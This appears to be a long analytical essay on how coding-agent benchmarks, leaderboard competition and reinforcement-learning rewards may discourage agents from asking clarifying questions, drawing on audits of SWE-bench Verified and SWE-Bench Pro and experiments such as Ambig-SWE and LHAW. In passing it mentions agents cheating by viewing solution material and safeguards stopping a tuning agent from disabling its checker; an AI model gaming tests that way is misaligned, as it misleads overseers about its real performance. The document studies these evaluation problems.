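People don't write GitHub issues to serve as benchmark tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from SymPy, a Python algebra library, whose entire text below the title is "Implementation of ASCII printing for Singularity Functions is needed." A programmer could reasonably lay out these functions in keyboard characters in several ways, but a test that compares the output character by character would accept only one.

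OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the hand-checked subset. According to Epoch AI, 93 software developers took part, with three reviewing each task. They checked that the issue was well specified, the tests were appropriate and nothing else made the task unreliable. They were instructed to count an issue as underspecified if it lacked information an expert would need to produce a successful solution. The parser issue is borderline by that standard, since an expert guessing between None and an error would be right about half the time.

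Epoch AI warns that some of the 500 remaining tasks may still be ambiguous. It had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which would be 25 to 50 tasks.

### Writing in what is missing

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and benchmarks. The benchmark's tasks are longer and come from larger code repositories. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* criticises earlier benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues, which makes the problems too simple. Scale instead had engineers add two texts to the issues: "requirements", which describe the behaviour the solution must have, and an "interface", which gives the names, locations and inputs of new functions or classes. For the parser, a requirement might read "On damaged input, raise an error", which answers the question the agent would otherwise need to ask.

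The added text can also give away part of the work. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes a Pro task in which the agent must add locale detection to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. (A locale is a computer's language and regional settings.) The hidden tests import a function called `get_best_parsable_locale` from a particular new file. The agent can't guess that name, so the task has to provide it. But a fuller hint, which a language model wrote in the style of Pro's additions, also specifies the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the error to raise. This hint is thirteen times as long as one that only declares the function, and it describes much of the solution.

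The paper then tests how much of this help agents need. On 131 Pro tasks, a narrow hint gives only the new names that the human fix and its tests share, an average of 1.2 per task. A hint that follows Pro's own selection gives an average of 17.2 names. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, solved 69.5% of the tasks with the narrow hint and between 70.2% and 72.5% with three broader ones. That difference is one to four tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance.

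In 66 of the 131 tasks, the narrow hint had to disclose at least one name. Without a hint, an agent could meet the issue's requirements exactly on those 66 tasks and still fail because it chose a different name. The 131 tasks aren't a random sample, because the experiment kept only tasks whose fixes introduce new names.

### What the 2026 audits found

In the audit behind its decision to drop Verified, OpenAI looked at 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked whatever they flagged. They found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

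That percentage applies to the hard problems OpenAI selected, not the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is already more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and o3 may have passed some unclear ones among them by luck or from memory.

The kind of fault determines whether a question would help:

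- **Narrow tests** enforce details of the implementation and reject other correct solutions. OpenAI found them in 35.5% of the audited problems, or about 49. Suppose the parser's user would be happy with any error, but the tests demand one called `DamagedFileError`. The user would truthfully answer "any error will do", and the agent would still fail.
- **Wide tests** check for something that the description didn't request. These appear to be OpenAI's second group, at 18.8%, or about 26 problems. Suppose the programmer who fixed the parser also made it log a warning, and the tests look for the warning. An answer would help only if the user happened to want the warning and the agent thought to ask about it.

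After this audit OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents investigated the tasks by running tests and inspecting files, and five engineers then reviewed each task the agents had flagged. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum thread, one participant separately audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. Some tests required the maintainers' exact class names. One person's audit is weaker evidence than a panel's, but it points to the same kinds of fault, even though the benchmark's designers had added requirements to prevent them.

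Agents can still pass some of the "broken" tasks. NeuronFeed reports that the best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no agent could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. One reason is that some tests check too little and let wrong solutions through. The engineers found these low-coverage tests in 9.4% of tasks. If the parser's tests never included a damaged file, both versions would pass, and a question about None would help the user without affecting the score.

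A second version of Pro has 642 tasks, compared with 731 in the original. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) reports pass rates of 91% to 92% on it for three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Answers to clarifying questions could raise these scores only on the remaining 8% or 9% of tasks, around 50 to 57 of them, and many of those failures may have nothing to do with missing information. These pass rates are the best evidence that a repaired benchmark can do without questions, but they don't prove that the task descriptions are complete, because lucky guesses, remembered fixes and generous hints also raise the pass rate.

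### Ambig-SWE: removing information on purpose

Audits can find gaps but can't measure how much an answer to a question would help. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured this by creating gaps they already knew how to fill. They assumed that the 500 issues in Verified were complete and had GPT-4o write a summary of each one that conveyed the general problem but was too abstract for a coding agent to solve. On average, the summaries kept only 8.5% of the specific items named in the originals.

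Each agent ran in OpenHands under three settings:

- *Full*: the agent gets the original issue, with the developers' discussion of it as extra hints, and can't ask anything.
- *Hidden*: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
- *Interaction*: the agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. This user holds the original issue, the hints and a list of the files that need changing. If the answer isn't there, it replies "I don't have that information."

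The models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are outdated, but the comparison between settings is still useful. All six models did significantly better in Interaction than in Hidden, by up to 74% in relative terms, but significantly worse than in Full.

| Model | Interaction, overall | Without file locations | With file locations | Interaction as a share of Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 60.82% | 67.24% | 89% |
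| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | 55.43% | 52.38% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 37.94% | 59.52% | up to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | 24.78% | 36.94% | up to 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7% | 4.62% | 13.19% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 4.28% | 6.34% | 54% |

The overall figures combine the next two columns, weighted by how often each model obtained file locations. Elsewhere in the paper, Vijayvargiya and colleagues report 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures don't match the table, so the order of the top two models is uncertain.

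Both file-location columns belong to the Interaction setting, so the rise from 37.94% to 59.52% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 compares the 9% of issues on which the model learned which files to change with the 91% on which it didn't. It doesn't measure the effect of letting the model ask questions. The model chose when to ask, so the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Asking for file locations also isn't a clarifying question, since an agent can search for the files.

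The Claude Sonnet models mostly explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six and obtained slightly more information, but often ignored it, for example by searching the code for a file after a user had told it where the file was.

### Noticing that something is missing

In the Interaction setting, the prompt told the agents that the user was holding back details, so they didn't have to notice that anything was missing. Without an explicit prompt to interact, the models almost never did, even when the summary left out nearly everything.

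In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full issue or the summary at random and made questions optional. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear; in the moderate one, to check carefully for missing information before starting; and in the strong one, that success depended on having all the details. They counted only questions in the first three turns. A model that decided at random whether to ask, or never asked, would be right 50% of the time.

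| Model | Right, neutral prompt | Right, moderate | Right, strong | Gaps missed, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

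Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts, so for the Interaction setting the researchers had to add a compulsory phase in which it could only ask questions. Llama asked nearly every time, whether or not the issue was missing information. Only the two Sonnet models could distinguish incomplete issues from complete ones reasonably well, and the contrast between the two kinds of issue was much starker here than in ordinary work.

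*Ask or Assume?* (2026) repeats the exercise with later models, again on a shortened version of Verified. It describes current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution". To spot missing information, it uses a separate agent from the one writing the code. This arrangement solved about 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and largely closed the gap with agents that had received the full issue. It also saved its questions for the more complex issues. The result suggests that newer models can recognise missing information when that is their only task.

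Neither experiment shows how many real issues are incomplete. The gaps in Ambig-SWE are larger than most natural ones, since even vague issues usually include an error message or some code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use naturally vague issues because nobody had written correct, complete versions of them. The simulated user may also be more cooperative than a real one.

### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

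Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, take a complete task, remove a piece of information and run agents on the result several times, usually three. One of their tasks asks for a spreadsheet whose header cells are sky blue, with the exact colour code. The altered version asks only for a change of background colour. They sort the altered tasks by what happens:

- The gap is **outcome-critical** if every run fails.
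- It is **divergent** if some runs succeed and the runs end in different states.
- It is **benign** if every run succeeds, because the agent can work out what is missing.

They discard a fourth group, in which the deletion leaves a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". An agent can do that correctly and still fail the original check.

Success also depends on how the information is removed. On altered office tasks from the benchmark TheAgentCompany, at least one of three runs succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when the information was deleted, but on 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase makes a confident wrong assumption more likely, while a deletion is easier to notice.

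The SWE-Bench Pro set has 100 altered tasks, of which 31 are outcome-critical, 34 divergent and 35 benign. This mixture was a design choice, so it doesn't measure how common each kind is. The next table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded on the outcome-critical tasks. The last column covers all 100 tasks.

| Model | Complete task | Information removed | Removed, but a user answers | Runs with a question |
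|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% | 35% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 failed every task that depended on the missing information, but asking for it restored almost all of its performance. It solved every benign task with or without a user, so its questions there didn't help. Over all 100 tasks, it asked about 290 questions in 300 runs and solved 22 more tasks, or about one for every 13 questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so it gained nothing from a user who had all the answers.

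Without asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the tasks labelled outcome-critical. One model may be able to use the code or general knowledge to fill a gap that stops another, so whether a task is complete depends partly on the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw this with Qwen 3 Coder, which was given only a summary about two-digit years in web dates but chose the right rule from its knowledge of internet standards.

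The parser task shows a weakness of the labels. It has two valid readings, a problem that Pu and colleagues call semantic ambiguity and set aside, but their procedure would still label it. If each run independently has a 45% chance of passing, the task would be labeled divergent 74% of the time, outcome-critical 17% and benign 9%. If a model instead picks None in every run and the tests require None, the gap will probably be labeled benign.

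### Vague questions with answers in the code

Some prompts are vague on purpose and still need no clarifying question. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about how large programs work and describes them as "intentionally underspecified". In one, a user of k6, a tool for testing websites under heavy load, reports that connection times drop to exactly 0 after the first request and wonders whether the measurement is faulty. The user doesn't say which part of the program to examine, but an agent can find the cause by reading and running the code. Later requests reuse the first connection, so there is no new connection to time.

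Such a prompt isn't underspecified in the sense used for Verified, because the agent can find the missing information by looking for it. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know either. In July 2026, Scale raised the limit for newer models from 250 steps to 500 to leave more room for exploration.

The prompts do leave open how much detail the user wants. An answer has to satisfy every item on a list that the agent can't see, and the lists average 12.3 facts. Three experts reviewed each list and removed items that a majority didn't support, which makes arbitrary requirements less likely. Even so, an agent could explain the zeros correctly and still fail because it left out a side issue.

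### How benchmark prompts differ from real ones

A benchmark could be complete and still be a poor guide to everyday work if real requests contain much less information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 problem statements from Verified and Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Each request was the first in its session, and GPT-5.4 labeled the information in it. Of the real requests, 88% gave a problem statement and little or nothing else, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark problems contained so little.

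They then shortened 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and rewrote them in a casual style, leaving error messages and code in the remaining text unchanged. All seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The ranking also changed, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

The style made almost no difference, and neither did most of the missing information. For bug fixes, leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's system and miscellaneous remarks lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and the drop was significant for all four models in this part of the experiment. For new features, the most useful extra detail was the reason for wanting the feature, which added 3.4 points on average. Only about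 5% of real requests include either the desired behaviour or the reason for wanting a feature.

The parser issue is a bug report that leaves out the desired behaviour, which is the omission that lowers the fix rate most. But the 8-point drop is an average over many bugs, and on most of them the missing sentence didn't change the result. An agent that asked "What should happen instead?" about every bug would ask 12 or 13 questions for each extra bug it fixed, even if every user knew the answer. For its questions to be worth the interruption, it would have to recognise the bugs where the answer matters.

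Kim and colleagues didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may infer more from the code. Real users may also be less vague than their first messages suggest. A developer who can reply to the agent may type one line and expect to add the rest later, whereas somebody reporting a bug to strangers on GitHub tends to include all the details at once. If so, first requests are short partly because users can talk to the agent, and an agent that never asks removes the exchange in which they would have added the rest.

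### Which gaps a question could close

Whether asking a question would help depends mostly on who has the missing information. If it is in the repository, where the agent can find it, as with the k6 timings or the length limit in the Django task, the agent doesn't need to ask.

If only the user has the missing information, an answer can turn a likely failure into a success. Examples include the desired behaviour of a buggy program and the outcome-critical gaps in LHAW. These are the cases in which ignoring questions distorts the score.

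Asking a real user is useless if the missing information exists only in the human-written fix and its tests. A person who reports a missing feature doesn't know that a programmer will later name the function `get_best_parsable_locale`. A simulated user with access to the tests could supply the name, but that would compensate for a fault in the benchmark, since any sensible name would do in ordinary work. An agent that fails such a task without asking hasn't shown poor judgement.

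The February audit allows a rough estimate of how many tasks in Verified an answer to a clarifying question might have helped with. Of the 82 or so faulty problems, about 49 have narrow tests, which an honest answer wouldn't fix. If the groups don't overlap, that leaves about 33, or 6.6% of the benchmark. This could be too high, because some wide tests check for things that no user had in mind, or too low, because the 362 unaudited tasks may include unclear ones that models passed by luck. The earlier worked example assumed 50 unclear tasks, somewhat more than 33, so the effect on the score would probably be smaller here.

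Designers can further reduce the number of underspecified tasks by writing more requirements into the descriptions, which also keeps narrow tests from rejecting correct solutions. But each addition removes a reason for a good agent to ask a question. The revised benchmark measures programming ability more fairly, though it gives less information about what an agent will do with the one-line requests that real users send.

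## Whether leaderboard competition puts pressure on developers

A benchmark can lead agents to guess instead of asking only if someone changes an agent because of its score. Companies have commercial reasons to care about scores, and some clearly tune their agents to raise them. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has made an agent ask fewer questions to climb a leaderboard.

### From a score to a design decision

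The critics' account of the pressure has four steps:

1. A company announces a model with a table of benchmark scores.
2. Journalists and buyers compare the scores with those of rival models.
3. Expecting this, the company picks the model version, prompts and harness that score highest.
4. Some of those choices make the agent less likely to ask the user anything.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with "a new tranche of benchmarks", which Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* treats as normal for a model launch. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts 15 rows of scores in Anthropic's table for those models, and one of the two models leads on 13. However, Anthropic chose the tests, and several rows have no score for Google's competing model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

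Journalists compare developers' benchmark scores. Fortune (2025) presented GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's response to worries that it was falling behind, and reported a SWE-Bench Pro score of 55.6%, more than 12 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said the frontier had "changed hands again" and described the index as a scorecard that both companies cite. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares results from the same launch with rivals' results test by test and connects them to Anthropic's expected stock-market debut.

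There is less evidence about buyers. The link to the stock-market debut is a journalist's interpretation and doesn't show that any investor or customer acted on a score. The trading firm Jane Street, a customer quoted on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, cites its own internal coding benchmarks and praises the model for code that needs "less iteration to reach production quality". Buyers who run private tests depend less on public leaderboards, but those tests may also give the agent no one to ask for clarification.

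*OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) shows how one developer responded to benchmark scores. The November 2024 announcement advertised a 53% resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified. Neubig and Wang write that their agent was already competitive on SWE-bench, but that they improved it further by changing both the model and the harness. They moved to a newer Claude model, changed how the model calls its tools and made it easier for the agent to move between directories. They describe the benefit to users as "more issues get resolved without human intervention".

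That statement directly supports the critics, because an agent that stops to ask whether to return None or raise an error needs a human to intervene. But none of the three changes concerns questions. OpenHands did forbid questions in its example SWE-bench function, but only for agents under test, not for customers' agents. The claim that pursuing higher scores leads to agents that ask fewer questions is therefore still an inference.

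### What the launch tables reward

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. The table below covers agent benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic cited for three launches: GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. The last column is an inference from what each benchmark grades.

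| Benchmark | Launch | What earns credit | Could a question earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | Passing tests, as in earlier versions | Very unlikely |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 | Professional work in several steps, with a partial-credit measure | Probably not, though work finished before the question might count |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 | A patch good enough to merge | Not by itself |
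| OSWorld 2.1 | Fable 5.2 | In the original version, the right final state of the computer | Not in the original version |
| AA-AnalystAgent | GPT-6.2 | Correct answers drawn from spreadsheets and reports | Not by itself |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | GPT-6.2 | Legal work that meets every requirement | Not by itself |
| FrontierSWE v2, AutomationBench | Fable 5.2 | Coding and business tasks | Unclear from the scores alone |

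The phrase "not by itself" allows for a benchmark that answers the agent's questions. On such a benchmark, a question could help the agent produce a better patch or document, and that output would earn the credit.

Some of these tests may give a model little to ask about. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, each Harvey assignment comes with a detailed brief, and a model has to find the relevant facts in several documents. On the main measure, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. This rule penalizes one kind of guessing, but an empty submission would presumably also score zero.

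Companies that sell coding agents also compete on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes version 2.1, which gives equal weight to three tests and averages three attempts at each task:

- **FrontierCode-AA 2.0** has 132 software engineering tasks. The original FrontierCode asks whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, so a question in place of a patch should fail.
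- **Terminal-Bench 4.1** has 66 command-line tasks. Unless this version has added replies to the older format, a question can't earn anything.
- **SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA** uses Scale's 124 questions about large programs, with adjusted grading. A clarifying question supplies none of the facts that an answer needs, although an agent could add one to a complete answer without losing credit.

One Terminal-Bench task is worth about half a point on the index (100 ÷ 66 ÷ 3). An agent that stopped to ask on six tasks it would otherwise have solved in every attempt would lose about 3 points. The page also compares agents' cost, running time, safety refusals and cheating, but has no section on questions to users. Its cost figure covers payments for using the model but not the cost of supervision, so it leaves out the hour a programmer might spend fixing an agent's wrong guesses.

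A lower score on the coding index didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the model scores 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol on that index, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores the same as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on SWE-Atlas, one of the index's three equally weighted tests, because it more often left out key facts. That loss alone would lower the index by 4.7 points, so gains on the other two tests must have offset some of it.

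OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes both models as giving better results with fewer output tokens. Shorter answers could explain the missing facts. If so, OpenAI may have accepted a lower public score to gain efficiency. OpenAI also had better numbers to advertise, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats several of them, including a 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a science benchmark.

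### How much tuning can change a score

SWE-bench doesn't prescribe a harness, so companies can report scores from their own. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) compares these scores with those from the open-source harness on SWE-bench's official leaderboard. Mistral's Devstral Small 2 scored 68% in Mistral's harness and 56.4% in the open-source one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% in OpenAI's harness and 26% in the open-source one.

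Mavrin traced much of the gpt-oss gap to tools. In the public logs, gpt-oss-120b called a file-editing tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. The model had evidently learned to use it in training. Mavrin then worked out which other tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b expected, supplied them, and sent messages in the format on which OpenAI had trained the model. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b then solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against OpenAI's published 60.7%. (Mavrin repeated runs that overflowed the model's memory, which may have helped a little.)

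These gaps are unrelated to clarifying questions and much larger than any loss a clarifying question is likely to cause. But Mavrin's harness shows how a technical choice can determine what happens when a model asks a question. The gpt-oss models send their reasoning, tool calls and messages to the user through separate channels, and the harness treats a final message to the user as the end of the task. If the model used that channel to ask whether the parser should return None, the run would stop there. Mavrin built the harness on mini-SWE-agent, which would have returned an error message and let the agent continue.

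Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, automated the tuning. They started with a harness that had only a shell tool and repeated four steps for ten rounds:

1. An agent attempts each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. Another agent reads the logs and works out why the runs failed or succeeded.
3. A further agent edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
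4. The results of the next round decide whether each edit stays.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 filled all three roles. In about 32 hours, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks out of 89. OpenAI's own Codex harness scored 71.9%. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues tuned the harness on the same tasks they scored it on and kept the best of the ten rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, the tuned harness scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500. On Terminal-Bench, however, the tuned harness also raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points.

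Lin and colleagues also tested parts of the tuned harness separately by adding each to the original harness. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3 and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. A ban on questions would normally go in the system prompt, so such a ban probably didn't cause the gains from the other parts.

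The method would still not favour questions, because it keeps edits according to their effect on the pass rate. If nobody answers, an edit that encourages the agent to ask about the parser can improve the result only by accident, while an edit that discourages asking might save a few steps. Automatic tuning could therefore remove questions without any engineer deciding to do so. This follows from the selection rule, but Lin and colleagues did not observe it.

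Some companies now sell this kind of tuning. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the data, harness and model for a customer's problem. Noeri reports a pass rate of 50.4% on a test of business operations, against 35.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gains carry over to tasks the system hadn't seen. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but if they hold, the customer's choice of test matters a great deal, because good questions could earn substantial credit on a test with a simulated user and none on a test without one.

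### Choosing favourable settings

Companies can also make a comparison more favorable without changing the agent. In OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which another model had taken over. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. In Anthropic's table, Fable's FrontierCode score comes from its second-highest setting and Carbon's from a medium one. Franzen reports that Fable scored lower at its highest setting, which also cost much more. Anthropic may have chosen the second-highest setting for the better score, the lower cost or both.

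Benchmark operators try to stop outright cheating. Artificial Analysis gives a successful attempt zero if the agent broke the rules, for example by looking at solution material on FrontierCode. Lin and colleagues prevented their editing agent from disabling the checker, replacing the model or raising its reasoning budget. These safeguards would not catch an agent that guesses `None`, because guessing breaks no rule.

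### Would asking change a ranking?

Developers' incentive to suppress questions depends on how many points an agent loses by asking and how close the competition is. In the earlier example, an agent that solves 90% of the clear tasks loses 4.5 points by stopping to ask. The leading agents solve far fewer tasks on newer benchmarks, so they would lose fewer points by asking.

Let *u* be the share of unclear tasks, each with two equally likely readings, and *c* the pass rate on clear tasks. An agent that guesses passes unclear tasks at half the rate of clear ones, so its score is *c* × (1 − *u*/2). An agent that stops to ask passes none of the unclear tasks, so it scores *u* × *c*/2 lower than the agent that guesses.

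The next table applies this to three close results in Franzen's account of the Fable 5.2 launch. It assumes that the higher-placed model stops to ask on every unclear task, that its rival guesses, and that each test is scored pass or fail. The 6.6% figure comes from the rough estimate for SWE-bench Verified and the 10% figure from the earlier example, so neither was measured on these newer tests.

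| Result | Lead, in points | Loss if 6.6% of tasks are unclear | Loss if 10% are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0: GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) over Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| AutomationBench: Gemini 4 Carbon (53.9%) over Claude Fable 5.2 (51.4%) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2: Claude Fable 5.2 (69.9%) over GPT-6 Astra (65.5%) | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

If 6.6% of tasks are unclear, no places change. At 10%, two of the three leads disappear. So an agent that ends its run with a question could lose a place, but only if unclear tasks are fairly common and the scores are close.

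If the harness keeps the run going after a question, the loss shrinks to about 0.2 points, as in the earlier example, and none of these results would change. A company that wants to protect its ranking therefore has good reason to prevent questions from ending a run, but little reason to train its model never to ask one.

The top scores are closer on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's Turkish-language report, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The top two are only about two tasks apart. At such low pass rates, though, an agent loses very little by stopping to ask, because it would probably have failed the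 task anyway.

### Why the pressure may not reach the product

A company can turn questions off for the test and leave them on for customers, much as OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex suggests. This takes one line in a prompt. It works less well if the model's tendency to ask comes from training, because the company then has to rely on the model to follow the instruction. GPT-5-mini's response to being told to guess suggests that a model may do so.

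GPT-6 Astra complicates the critics' argument. OpenAI describes the model as readier to ask, yet it launched with large gains on agent benchmarks. The Next Web (2026) reports that it scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidently a developer can make a model readier to ask and still advertise better scores. However, Astra might have scored slightly higher without the change, or OpenAI may have told it not to ask during the tests.

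Benchmarks also lose their influence, as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro did at OpenAI. Fable 5.2's 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which TecAdmin takes from Anthropic's own table, leaves little room for later models to stand out. But critics object to the format, and a new benchmark can keep it. If developers move from one test without a user to another, the incentive stays the same.

Developers also accept lower scores when they care enough about something else. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPx. Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of third without the three fields in which the filters intervened. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons to keep those filters, because misuse in biology or cybersecurity could do serious harm. A wrong guess about a parser is a much smaller problem, so the same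 companies might be less willing to accept a lower rank to prevent one.

Customers can push developers toward or away from clarifying questions. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who praises the model for exposing unsupported assumptions and turning gaps into "concrete drafting positions". An agent that does this tells the lawyer what is missing but still finishes the draft without asking. OpenAI's Slovak version of the page promotes the model's ability to take in new requirements during a task and answer the user's follow-up questions, neither of which requires the agent to ask anything. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that testers found the models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clear communication therefore helps sell models, but these examples don't show that customers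 want more clarifying questions.

Franzen suggests that engineering teams measure how often someone has to step in to redirect an agent. An agent that returns None when the user wanted an error would do badly on that measure. But if a team also counted each answered question as an intervention, an agent that first asked which behavior the user wanted would do no better.

Public comparisons could report such behaviour separately from the main score. Artificial Analysis already does something similar for factual questions by measuring how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On this measure, where lower is better, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 55%, while Astra came second on accuracy in the same test. For agents, ClarEval, SWE-Clar and Dialogue-SWEBench supply answers to an agent's questions, but none of them is among the launch benchmarks listed above.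 Until companies advertise results on tests like these, a model that asks good questions gains little in the comparisons that the press reports.

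## How the format enters reinforcement-learning training

A leaderboard score changes a model only if a developer acts on it, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores to update the model directly. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now run this training on very large collections of tasks in SWE-bench's format, in which asking the user a question earns no reward.

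### From benchmark task to training environment

SWE-bench came with 19,008 extra tasks for training, but these had no containers in which an agent could run the code. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, introduced SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks with working containers. They ran SWE-bench's extraction script on 358 Python repositories, which gave 64,689 candidate tasks, and then built containers for tasks from 11 of the repositories, which took about 200 hours of manual work. None of the 11 repositories appears in SWE-bench, so a developer can train a model on SWE-Gym and test it on SWE-bench.

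*SWE-World* (2026) defines such a task as (*R*, *b*, *d*, *U*), where *R* is the repository, *b* the saved version of the code the agent starts from, *d* the problem statement and *U* the tests. The definition does not include a user. The reward follows SWE-bench's scoring rule, which gives 1 if the patch passes every required test and 0 otherwise.

Training tasks for computer use have the same form. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every task's checking script to give 0 to the untouched starting state and 1 to a completed reference state. This sensibly rules out scripts that reward an agent for doing nothing. But an agent that asks a question before touching anything leaves the machine in the starting state, so a run that ends there scores 0.

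### Training at scale

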